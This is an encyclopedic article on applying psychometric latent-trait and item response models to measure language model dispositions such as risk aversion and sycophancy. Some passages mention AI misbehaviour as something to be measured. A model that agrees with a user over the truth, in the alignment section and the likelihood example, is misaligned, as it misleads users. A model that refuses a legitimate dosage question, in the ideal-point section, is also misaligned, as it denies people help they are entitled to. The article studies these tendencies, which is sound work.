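# Psychometric latent-trait models applied to language model behavior

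## The idea of a latent trait and how it came to be applied to language models

Psychometrics measures psychological attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, extraversion or depression. Psychometricians ask people many questions, look at which answers tend to occur together, and explain the pattern by an unobserved quantity called a latent trait, usually written θ (theta). Since about 2022, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. They want to score a model's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks or agrees with a mistaken user, so that they can compare models. It is an open question whether a score means the same thing for a model as for a person, or for a small model as for a large one.

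### Items, keys and the Big Five

An item is one question, statement or scenario whose scored response counts as evidence about a trait. The respondent is whatever is assigned a trait value. In a human study this is a person, and in a model study it is the model, a character the model plays, or a single run. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of personality items. Its sample questionnaire has 50 short statements, including "Am the life of the party" and "Don't talk a lot". Respondents rate how accurately each statement describes them, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate).

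Agreement with the first of these statements indicates more extraversion, so the item is forward-keyed. Agreement with the second indicates less, so the item is reverse-keyed, and the scorer subtracts the answer from 6, so a 2 becomes a 4. The extraversion scale has five items of each kind. According to IPIP's guidance, mixing the two encourages respondents to attend to the content of each statement. Mixing also limits the error in the score when they don't. Someone who ticks "very accurate" for all ten items gets five 5s and five 1s, a mean of 3, however sociable that person is.

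The 50 items cover the Big Five, the most widely used description of human personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists found these five dimensions by studying which descriptions of people tend to go together. For example, people described as talkative also tend to be described as outgoing and energetic, and extraversion is the name for what those words share. The Big Five summarizes how people differ, and language models may not differ in the same ways.

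### From answers to a trait

The simplest way to score a scale is to add up the answers after reversing the reverse-keyed ones, or to average them, which comes to the same thing. A latent-trait model goes further and states how the trait produces each answer. In its linear form, with answers and trait both expressed as standard deviations from the average, the answer to item i is

xᵢ = λᵢθ + eᵢ

Here λᵢ (lambda) is the item's loading, or how strongly it reflects the trait, and eᵢ is error, which includes everything else that affected the answer. Local independence is the assumption that the trait accounts for any connection between items. Among respondents with the same θ, the answer to one item doesn't help predict the answer to another.

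This example uses three extraversion items from the IPIP questionnaire with invented loadings: 0.8 for "Am the life of the party", 0.6 for "Start conversations" and, after reversal, 0.7 for "Don't talk a lot". Under local independence, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings, so the first two should correlate at 0.48, the first and third at 0.56, and the second and third at 0.42. Researchers work in the other direction, calculating loadings from correlations. The squared loading of the first item is 0.48 × 0.56 / 0.42 = 0.64, so its loading is 0.8. Three items can nearly always be made to fit the model. With a fourth item, four loadings have to account for six correlations, so the data can contradict the model.

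Local independence fails when items share something besides the trait. "Don't talk a lot" and "Have little to say" are both about talking, and may correlate more strongly than extraversion alone would explain. Similarly, if a language model favors the first option in every list, that bias affects all of its answers.

The sum score and the estimated trait can rank respondents differently even when the model holds. If each item has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference population, the standard regression estimate of θ multiplies each answer's distance from 3 by a weight proportional to λᵢ/(1 − λᵢ²), so items with high loadings count for more.

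| Item | Loading | Weight | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | 0.8 | 0.52 | 5 | 4 |
| Start conversations | 0.6 | 0.22 | 4 | 5 |
| Don't talk a lot (reversed) | 0.7 | 0.32 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum score | | | 13 | 13 |
| Estimated θ | | | 1.57 | 1.27 |

*Thinking twice about sum scores* (McNeish and Wolf, 2020) shows the same effect in real data from 301 people who answered six ability items. The standardized loadings ranged from 0.17 to 0.85, and the sum score accounted for only 76% of the variance in the trait estimates. This example is unfavorable to sum scores because half of the items test verbal skill and the other half test speed. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* (2024) defends sum scores, arguing that a score's value comes from predicting events that matter in practice. Many studies of language models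 report plain averages and so treat every item as equally informative, often without checking that assumption.

Whichever score researchers use, they want it to have reliability, validity and measurement invariance. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that would reappear if they repeated the measurement under equally acceptable conditions. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the trait it is named after. Measurement invariance holds when respondents with the same trait value have the same response probabilities, whatever group they belong to. Borsboom and Molenaar (2015), in *Psychometrics*, note that psychometricians largely agree on what reliability is but still dispute what validity is. Scores are somewhat stable over time, at least for people. On a four-item IPIP extraversion scale, scores taken a year apart correlate at 0.75.

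### From mental tests to tests of models

The idea of a latent trait began as an explanation of school marks and simple sensory tests. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that children who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and he proposed that a single general ability explained this. During the First World War, the United States Army tested recruits on a large scale with its Alpha and Beta tests. According to Borsboom and Molenaar, the resulting data prompted questions about test quality that led to modern psychometric theory.

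In 1951 the American psychologist Lee Cronbach popularized coefficient alpha, still the usual index of how consistent a scale's items are with one another. In 1955 he and Paul Meehl described what it takes to show that a test measures a theoretical construct, and in 1972 he and his colleagues published generalizability theory, which separates the sources of error in a score. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model in 1960 that gives the probability of a correct answer as a function of the person's ability and the item's difficulty. The item response curves now used for language models derive partly from it.

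In the systematic review *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) trace the practice of giving mental tests to computers to a 1964 program that solved parts of intelligence tests. A program needs to handle ordinary language before it can take a personality test, which includes questions such as whether the respondent enjoys parties.

By 2022 models could do so. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) turned IPIP statements into a multiple-choice test called the Machine Personality Inventory. A model rates how accurately each statement describes it, on a five-point scale from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate", and its score for each Big Five trait is the average across that trait's items. Jiang and colleagues also computed the standard deviation of a model's scored answers within each trait, reasoning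 that a stable personality should produce similar scores on similar items. A later version of the paper reports that two models, Alpaca and GPT-3.5, reached human-level consistency. The figures support this for Alpaca, whose standard deviations ran from 0.87 to 1.08 against about 1.0 for people, but not for GPT-3.5, whose standard deviations ran from 1.22 to 1.76. An older model, BART, averaged 3.00 on openness with a standard deviation of 2.00, the largest the scale allows, which occurs only when half of the scored answers are 5s and the other half 1s.

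Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a 60-item questionnaire for the HEXACO model, which adds honesty-humility to a variant of the Big Five. They presented each item separately and collected 100 answers at each of ten settings of temperature, the parameter that controls how random the output is, plus a single answer at temperature zero. GPT-3's averages fell broadly within the range of the human samples. For example, its average extraversion score was 3.51, against 3.47 for male and 3.49 for female college students. The standard deviation of its extraversion scores was much smaller, at 0.14, against 0.63 for the male students and 0.59 for the female students. The students' standard deviations measure differences between people, while GPT-3's measures variation in one model's output, so the similar averages are weak evidence that the same trait lies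 behind both. Some correlations between GPT-3's traits matched the human ones and others did not, with no consistent pattern.

Researchers soon questioned the method. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) varied the order of the answer options and found that small GPT models chose the same option for nearly every statement. The smallest version of GPT-2 picked "very accurate" between 78% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the order.

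The field grew nonetheless. *The high dimensional psychological profile and cultural bias of ChatGPT* (2024) administered 44 questionnaires to a single chatbot. A review by Ye and colleagues lists fifteen theories or inventories for personality, values, morality and political attitudes alone, several of which have more than one questionnaire. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) profiled models on 20 dimensions in both Chinese and English. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released 8,376 items, written by a language model, for 28 tendencies that range from risk aversion to need for power. A second language model judged the range of levels of the tendency at which each item's intended answer was right. Its range matched the item's label exactly in 30.5% of cases and was within one level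 at both ends in 83.2%. This comparison checks the labels but does not yet place any AI system on the 28 scales.

Most of this work avoids claims about models' inner lives. *AI Psychometrics*, by Pellert and colleagues, says that models acquire traits only "metaphorically speaking", from the personalities and beliefs that human authors left in the training text. Ye and colleagues use "construct" for a systematic pattern in a model's responses and take no position on what underlies it. They also argue that merely administering a scale and reporting the scores has limited scientific value. One reason is that models are much more sensitive than people to how a test is presented. According to IPIP's guidance for users, item order and the number of response options have little effect on results, but Ye and colleagues cite several studies in which reordering the options or rewording the prompt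 systematically shifted a model's answers.

### Disposition and capability

A capability is what a model can do. A disposition, which some authors call a propensity, is a model's systematic tendency to behave in a certain way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be fully able to find the best allocation and still produce poor ones because it favors workers of a certain age or gender. A test of planning ability that left out age and gender would not detect this bias.

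In the standard models, more of a capability never lowers the chance of success, but a respondent can fail by having too much or too little of a disposition. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best on average. A very cautious respondent takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, even though both may be able to do the arithmetic. The chance of success therefore peaks within a band of risk aversion, whereas it would keep rising with an ability.

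A test can confuse ability with preference, because a model that misreads an item still gives an answer, which the scorer may take for a preference. For this reason, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote easy items, each with a third option that no strongly biased respondent should choose. Their items record a model's choices in a task rather than its statements about itself, which personality inventories record. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) holds that traits, unlike abilities, can usually be measured directly only through introspection. That is a weak basis for measuring a language model, since nobody has established that its self-descriptions come from anything like introspection, and its choices can be observed instead.

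### Why alignment researchers want the numbers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and many of its concerns are about dispositions, such as sycophancy. In *Machine Psychometrics*, a position paper from an AI company, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) define sycophancy as a tendency to put agreement with the user ahead of truth, and point out that a model can have it while performing well on ordinary tasks. Romero and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Code of Practice among the sources that recommend taking propensities into account.

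Developers especially want to know whether a disposition changes predictably with model size, because they could then predict a large model's behavior from tests on small ones. Ye and colleagues studied the Llama 2, Qwen and Yi model families and report that larger models are generally closer to desirable human values, though this pattern does not hold between models from different periods or with different training. Studying how a disposition changes with size requires a quantity that means the same thing at every size.

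The option-order experiment of 2023 shows what goes wrong otherwise. With one ordering of the options, a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size) answered "very accurate" to every statement. Since 56% of the items were forward-keyed, its average score over the whole questionnaire works out to 3.24. Under the same ordering, GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, answered "very inaccurate" 99.5% of the time, which gives an average of about 2.76. A graph of score against size would show a fall of about half a point, caused entirely by the scoring key.

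Larger and newer models read the items better, but their scores may be hard to compare with those of smaller models. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the correlations between questionnaire scales in models with those in people, and found that the resemblance increased with model size. Models of 7 billion parameters or more also exaggerated the human pattern. Even after a correction for unreliability in the human data, a difference of 0.10 between two human correlations corresponded to a difference of roughly 0.12 to 0.14 in the models. If extraversion correlates differently with the other traits in small and large models, equal scores may not represent equal amounts of the same trait.

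There may also be no stable quantity to compare. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) proposes that a profile describes a model only to the extent that a trait produces it, and that such a profile should reappear when the items, the framing or the task change. If the profile changes with how the questions are asked, it describes the instrument at least as much as the model.

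## What counts as one respondent: a model, a persona or a single sample

In a human study, each person gets one θ, and it is clear who counts as one person. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, play thousands of characters on request and run in many copies at once. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) asked whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary somewhat, or a population in which each answer comes from a newly drawn member. Earlier researchers had assumed one or the other without establishing which was right. The choice determines which differences a researcher can observe, and so what the trait scores describe.

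### Three choices in use

The simplest choice is to count each model once, in its default state. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* put every item to 56 models in a fresh chat at temperature zero, which removes sampling noise. It counted the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as two respondents because each is a separately trained system. All the variation then lies between models, and θ describes how one model's default behavior differs from that of the others in the sample. The paper justifies the choice by noting that people mostly use models in their default state, but it also says that what constitutes a "model individual" remains an open question. Samples are also small compared with those in human studies, and the paper's human comparison group for the personality questionnaire had 20,993 members.

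Other researchers count each persona as a respondent. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) uses data from 2,058 people who had completed a set of questionnaires. A model received one person's answers to a single questionnaire, item by item, and filled in a different questionnaire as that person. This was done for 40 people per pair of questionnaires. Here the variation between respondents comes from the prompts, and θ describes a character as the model plays it. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) state in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* that their persona research does not concern the models' own personality.

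Persona data may contain little information about differences between models. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the choice of model explained 0.3% of the variance in the personas' self-reports and 2.6% of the variance in observers' ratings, while differences between conversations under identical conditions explained about 7%. The models still differed in how strongly they expressed a persona. On a 36-point scale, personas of moderate intensity averaged 15.7 when Claude played them and 22.1 when GPT OSS did. The prompt around a persona can also affect the answers. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) combined five personas with equivalent rewordings of the rest of the prompt in 13 small models. For a substantial share of items, the rewordings changed the answers more than switching personas did.

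The remaining choice is to count each sampled run as a respondent. Differences between respondents then come from the randomness in generating text, and each θ describes a single run. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) proposes defining a model's personality as the distribution over many runs, including its mean and variance. That distribution can be very narrow. When Sühr and colleagues used neither personas nor a preset first answer, the questionnaire answers varied too little for a factor analysis, even at higher temperatures.

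Runs of one model are repeated measurements of the same thing. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge ten times per item whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. A model that misjudged an item tended to misjudge it again. On the balanced half-correct set of items, the correlation between two ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More runs let researchers estimate more precisely how a given model answers a given prompt, but they add no information about other models or prompts. The statistical analysis in *The Personality Illusion* (2025) accounts for this by giving each model, temperature and prompt its own baseline, which all runs under that condition share.

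### Why structure between respondents need not hold within one

Suppose a latent-trait model gives respondents at a certain level of risk aversion a 0.7 probability of taking the safe option. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) distinguishes two readings of this probability. On the "stochastic subject" reading, every such respondent takes the safe option in 70% of attempts. On the "repeated sampling" reading, 70% of these respondents always take it and 30% never do. Answers collected on a single occasion cannot show which reading is correct. At temperature zero a model essentially repeats its answer, which leaves only the repeated-sampling reading. At higher temperatures a model has a probability for each answer, though it need not be 0.7 for every model at that trait level.

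Psychologists identify traits by comparing respondents, and a pattern found across respondents may not exist within any one of them. In the following invented example, three models each receive 100 borderline requests under three system prompts (instructions that a developer places before a conversation). Each cell gives the number of refusals, then the number of answers that carry a warning.

| System prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
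|---|---|---|---|
| Be helpful | 6, 24 | 16, 34 | 26, 44 |
| Neutral | 10, 20 | 20, 30 | 30, 40 |
| Be careful | 14, 16 | 24, 26 | 34, 36 |

Along each row, models that refuse more also warn more, and the correlation is +1. Down each column, prompts that produce more refusals produce fewer warnings, and the correlation is −1. Pooling all nine cells gives 0.72, which is true of neither comparison. The numbers follow a simple rule:

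refusals = c + s
warnings = c + 10 − s

Here c is the model's general caution (10, 20 or 30) and s is the effect of the prompt (−4, 0 or 4). More cautious models both refuse more and warn more. Within one model, however, refusals replace warnings, because a refused request cannot also receive an answer with a warning. Factor analysis across the models would yield a dimension of caution on which both behaviors load positively, whereas across prompts to one model the two loadings would have opposite signs. A developer who relied on the comparison across models would expect the careful prompt to increase Model A's warnings from 20 to 24, but they fall to 16.

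Borsboom and colleagues contrast intelligence with height, which has the same effect whether it differs between people or changes within one person. Einstein in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller man. Nobody has shown anything similar for most psychological traits. Borsboom and colleagues also describe how Einstein would complete a number series, by perceiving the task, drawing on memory and arriving at an insight, and find no step at which "general intelligence" enters. They conclude that differences in a trait may cause differences in scores between people, but a model of those differences gives no reason to treat the trait as a cause inside one person. Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within the individual. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong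 assumptions behind latent-variable models.

The general condition for moving between the two levels is ergodicity, a concept from physics that the psychologist Peter Molenaar brought into this debate in 2004. Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, restates the argument with a box of scores whose three axes are persons, variables and occasions. One slice through the box holds many persons on a single occasion, and another holds a single person on many occasions. In an ergodic process both slices have the same statistical structure. For normally distributed processes this requires

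- stationarity: each person's averages stay constant, without cycles, and the dependence between occasions is a matter only of how far apart they are;
- homogeneity: every person follows the same model, with the same number of factors, the same loadings and the same error variances.

If either condition fails, results from one slice have no lawful relation to results from the other.

For language models, prompts or runs take the place of occasions. A model with fixed weights that answers a fixed set of prompts in fresh chats meets the stationarity condition almost by construction, but homogeneity is a problem. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) explains that homogeneity also requires every individual to have the same mean over time. Any lasting difference between respondents therefore violates it, and a trait score should capture exactly those differences.

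Human data show that relationships between variables can differ within and between people. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, give the standard example of typing, where a person who speeds up makes more errors, but fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones because they are better at typing. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* summarizes an analysis of six samples by Fisher and colleagues, in which the variance within individuals was up to four times that within groups. Fear and avoidance always correlated positively between people, but they correlated negatively within a small portion of individuals. A factor model that fits well across individuals doesn't show that they share the same factor structure. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which each individual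 had a different structure, and a model with one or two factors still fitted the data across individuals very well.

Researchers can check this far more easily in language models than in people. Borsboom and colleagues considered it untestable whether a measurement model holds for each individual person, because the test would require repeating an item many times and wiping the person's memory in between. With a language model, a researcher can clear the memory of earlier answers by opening a new chat. The researcher can then fill in both the rows and the columns of a table like the one above and see whether the same dimension appears in each.

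### Hard cases

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses the "deployed model configuration" as its unit, which is a model together with its prompting and sampling settings. This is a sensible starting point because researchers must state what they held fixed. Whether two configurations count as two respondents or as one respondent under two conditions depends on the claim the researcher is making.

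Developers often fine-tune one base model for different purposes. The resulting models have different weights and may behave differently, so they are separate respondents, but they share most of their training history. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) applied statistical tests to the weights of 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture and found six unconnected groups, each descended from a base model trained from scratch. A study of all 21 models would therefore have 21 respondents from six lineages.

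Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can turn this off without changing the weights. In the 56-model study, the proprietary models took the personality questionnaire in both modes but the risk tasks only without reasoning. If switching modes shifts every model's score equally, the models keep their order and the mode is only a condition of measurement. But one θ per model is misleading if switching changes their order, and each model then needs a separate θ for each mode.

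A bank's customer-service assistant may be a general-purpose model with a page of instructions in its system prompt. Technically, those instructions work just like a persona prompt. Anyone interested in how the assistant behaves should treat the model and the instructions together as the respondent, because a score for the model alone is only a prediction about the assistant. Even a model's baseline score may reflect added instructions. In the 56-model study, the "default state" included a system message telling the model to act as a respondent and output only a valid answer.

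Researchers reach most proprietary models through an API, a connection to the company's servers, and the company can replace the model behind it without notice. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) warns that behavior can change between versions in no consistent direction, and that researchers who use models as survey respondents usually report only one version. The 56-model study queried its proprietary models for personality on April 15, 2026 and for risk on May 27. If a company changed its model between those dates, that model's personality and risk scores would belong to different respondents. Every score should therefore be reported with a fixed model version, or at least an access date, because the model's name is not enough to identify it.

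### Related models are not independent draws

Most statistical tests assume that each respondent adds new information. Language models may not, because developers train them on much of the same text, release several sizes made by similar methods, and sometimes train one model on another's outputs (distillation). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much models' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Each model disagreed with the human majority on 28% to 36% of the pairs. All nine were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

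If n models' errors have an average correlation of r̄, the effective number of independent models is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r̄)

Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391 between the models' errors, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent models. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation was 0.06, so item difficulty explains only a little of the original correlation.

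Dependence is stronger between models from the same family. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 configurations to check product labels. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, and the whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) used a larger panel of 32 models and still obtained only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes when it scored answers as right or wrong. The effective size depends on the quantity measured, and it was 2.30 to 3.75 when the paper compared the models' predictions with the full distribution of human answers.

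These figures don't carry over directly to dispositions, which have no right answers. A tendency that all models share cannot distort a correlation across models, because it cancels out when they are compared, but it does limit the conclusions to models trained in similar ways. Clustering by family is a bigger problem because it reduces the effective sample size. Suppose 56 models come from 14 families of four, and a trait correlates at 0.6 between members of a family and at zero between families. For estimating the average trait, the 56 models count as only 56 / (1 + 3 × 0.6) = 20 independent models. For testing whether two such traits are related, the calculation uses the product of their family correlations, 0.36, instead of 0.6, which gives about 27. The smallest correlation significant at the 5% level then rises from 0.26 to 0.38.

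Linguists have the same difficulty with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) handles it by splitting each language's latent value into a part shared with its family and a part of its own. In an analysis of whether two grammatical features go together, the data overwhelmingly favored this model over one that treated languages as independent. The analysis found a correlation across families but could not determine whether the features were also correlated within them. The same split would suit model families if researchers know which models belong together. Company names are an imperfect guide, since the weight tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Meta's Llama 2. Such tests would probably miss the link between two models if one was distilled from the other but trained from scratch.

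Tieman and Markou's method measures similarity between models without requiring knowledge of how they are related. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 model configurations and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than apart, after removing what length and character frequencies would explain. Pairs with less shared structure less often chose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, with a modest average partial correlation of −0.22. Each configuration appears in 37 of the 703 pairs, so they calculated uncertainty by resampling models instead of pairs, as any comparison between pairs of models should.

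## Item response models for ability and for disposition

The linear model xᵢ = λᵢθ + eᵢ treats an answer as a quantity that can take any value. On many items, however, a language model either chooses the keyed option or doesn't. Item response theory, which Rasch helped to found, models the probability of each outcome. An item response function gives this probability at every level of θ.

### Curves that only rise

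Rasch's model is also known as the one-parameter logistic model because each item has a single parameter, its location b:

P(success) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. In an ability test, b is the item's difficulty, and a respondent whose θ equals b succeeds half the time. The probability of success is 0.73 when θ is one unit above b and 0.88 when it is two units above. Revelle's textbook chapter *The “New Psychometrics”* compares this to the high jump, where the jumper's ability and the height of the bar lie on the same scale and only the difference between them matters.

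Under the Rasch model, the number of successes carries all the information about θ that the answers contain. Two respondents who each pass seven of ten items get the same estimate, whichever seven they passed. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) proves this and concludes that researchers should test whether the Rasch model fits the data before trusting a language model's average score on a benchmark.

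It often won't, because some items separate respondents better than others. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) therefore adds a discrimination a, which sets the steepness of the curve:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

For a respondent one unit above the item's location, the probability of success is 0.62 if the discrimination a is 0.5, 0.73 if a = 1 and 0.88 if a = 2. A factor loading λ corresponds to a discrimination of about 1.7λ/√(1 − λ²), so a loading of 0.8 corresponds to a discrimination of about 2.3. In this model, each success counts toward the estimate of θ in proportion to the item's discrimination.

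In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) fitted the item response model to answers from about 6,500 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Discrimination varied widely by subject, averaging 1.93 in high school government and politics but 0.16 in high school mathematics. In mathematics, 121 of the 270 items had a discrimination of zero, so they did nothing to separate stronger models from weaker ones, although a plain average weights them the same as every other item.

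When items differ in discrimination, their curves cross, so one item can be harder than another for weak respondents but easier for strong ones. Some psychometricians reject the two-parameter model for this reason. However, *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that respondents keep the same order on every item, since a model with a higher θ always has a higher predicted chance of success. The paper relaxes this constraint by placing models and items in a shared space, where the distance between a model and an item also affects the chance of success.

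### Estimating θ and fixing the scale

Researchers usually estimate θ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed answers most probable. Suppose three items test whether a model gives in to a user who wrongly contradicts it. The user claims to be an expert in one item (b = −1), gives no credentials in another (b = 0) and admits to guessing in the last (b = 1). Each item has a discrimination of 1, and "success" here just means giving in. A model gives in to the first two users but not to the one who is guessing. Local independence allows the probabilities to be multiplied:

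L(θ) = σ(θ + 1) × σ(θ) × (1 − σ(θ − 1))

The likelihood is 0.27 at θ = 0, 0.33 at θ = 0.8 and 0.23 at θ = 2. It peaks at about θ = 0.80, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate.

Three items give a very imprecise estimate. Each item contributes information equal to a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the respondent is equally likely to succeed or fail. The standard error, one divided by the square root of the total information, is about 1.3 here. If the model had given in to all three users, the likelihood would keep rising with θ and there would be no finite estimate. A test therefore needs items extreme enough that even a very sycophantic model sometimes does not give in.

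The answers determine only the product a(θ − b), not the origin or unit of the scale, so researchers have to set those by convention. For example, a respondent with θ = 1 has a 0.73 chance of success on an item with b = 0 and a = 1. If we multiply every θ and b by 10, add 50 to each, and divide every a by 10, the values become θ = 60, b = 50 and a = 0.1, but the chance is still 0.73. Takayama and Shimizu gave a reference group of models a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each subject, which is why they warn against comparing abilities across subjects. Likewise, risk-aversion scores from different studies aren't comparable until someone links their scales.

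Rating scales need one more step. Samejima's graded response model, from the late 1960s, treats a five-point item as four thresholds. The probability of answering k or higher is σ(a(θ − bₖ)), and the probability of answering exactly k is the difference between two neighboring curves. With a slope of 1 and thresholds at −2, −1, 1 and 2, the answer probabilities are:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average answer |
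|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 3.0 |
| θ = 1 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 3.6 |

The middle answer is most likely for respondents in the middle of the scale, but the average answer always rises with θ.

### When too much and too little both fail

A response curve that only rises suits ability but not caution, because a model can fail by being too cautious or not cautious enough. For example, when a user asks for the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller, the right response may be to give the dose with a warning. A reckless model leaves out the warning, and an overcautious one refuses to answer. If the chance of success is 0.1 at caution level θ = −2, 0.9 at θ = 0 and 0.1 at θ = 2, with equally many models at each level, the best-fitting two-parameter curve is flat. A researcher would then discard the item as uninformative, although it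 separates moderate models from extreme ones very well. A total score over many such items would also give the reckless and overcautious models the same low result.

Psychologists encountered this problem when they began to measure attitudes. *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* (Tay and Ng, 2018) contrasts two ways of responding to an item. In an ability test, people with more ability are more likely to answer an item correctly, and models of this pattern are called dominance models. When people describe themselves, they may instead agree with a statement to the extent that it is close to their own position. A political moderate rejects an extreme statement, but an extremist may also reject a moderate one. In models of this second pattern, called ideal-point or unfolding models, the probability of agreement depends on the distance |θ − b| between the person's position θ and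 the statement's position b.

The usual unfolding model, the generalized graded unfolding model of 2000, is based on the observation that people can disagree with a statement "from below" or "from above". It treats these as separate responses on a rising scale and then folds the scale so that both count as "disagree". *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (Lei and Rodriguez, 2026) criticizes two of its properties: its curves are symmetrical around the item's location, and respondents at both extremes must disagree. The model therefore can't describe a statement that both extremes endorse, and rewording an item in the negative can change the estimates of θ. The paper's alternative allows asymmetrical curves and uses the data to determine which way an item points. For two-option items, it becomes an ordinary rising curve when one of the points that attract respondents goes to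 infinity.

Using the wrong model can distort results. Tay and Ng cite a mathematical result that principal components analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds two components in ideal-point data generated by a single trait. This may have prolonged the debate over whether happiness and sadness are opposites or separate dimensions. In data from consulting firms, ideal-point scoring found a curved relationship between conscientiousness and every measure of job performance, whereas dominance scoring found one in 37.5% to 75% of cases. Other studies found no practical difference between the two methods. Ideal-point scoring can also produce errors. In simulations where respondents followed a dominance process, it detected curves that weren't there. Samples of around 2,000 may reduce that risk, but few studies of language models have so many respondents.

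Researchers have not settled which type of model suits personality items. Revelle notes that most analyses assume rising curves and that some researchers recommend the alternative. Tay and Ng suppose that matching happens within each person, so repeated choices by a single respondent would test their assumption directly.

### The bilogistic model

In February 2026, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adapted the ideal-point approach to tests of AI systems. Each item has an ideal band from b_l to b_u, and a respondent is likely to succeed if its θ lies within the band. Their starting point is the product of a rising curve and a falling one:

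P = σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

This product makes the probability of success too low at the center of the band. For a band from −1 to 1 and a slope of 1, it is only 0.53, so even a perfectly balanced respondent would fail almost half the time. The peak is lower still for narrower bands, but a narrow band should reduce the range of dispositions that lead to success without making success unlikely at the best level. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a respondent that favors red over blue and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red causes failure, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. An unbiased respondent should choose correctly in both cases.

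Dividing by the height of the peak raises the center to 1, but it also raises the edges to 0.82. The edges should be near 0.5, as at the location of a two-parameter item. The final model therefore also steepens the slope according to the half-width of the band, r = (b_u − b_l)/2:

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

P = σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

In the example, r = 1, so a′ = 1 + 2.72 − 1 = 2.72. At the center, both curves equal σ(2.72) = 0.938, and dividing their product by 0.938² gives 1. At θ = 1, the curves are 0.996 and 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.57.

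| Version, for a band from −1 to 1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the two curves | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Divided by its peak | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Divided by its peak, with the steeper slope | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.07 |

With a base slope of 1, the probability at the edge never exceeds 0.57, however wide the band is, so this example is the least accurate case.

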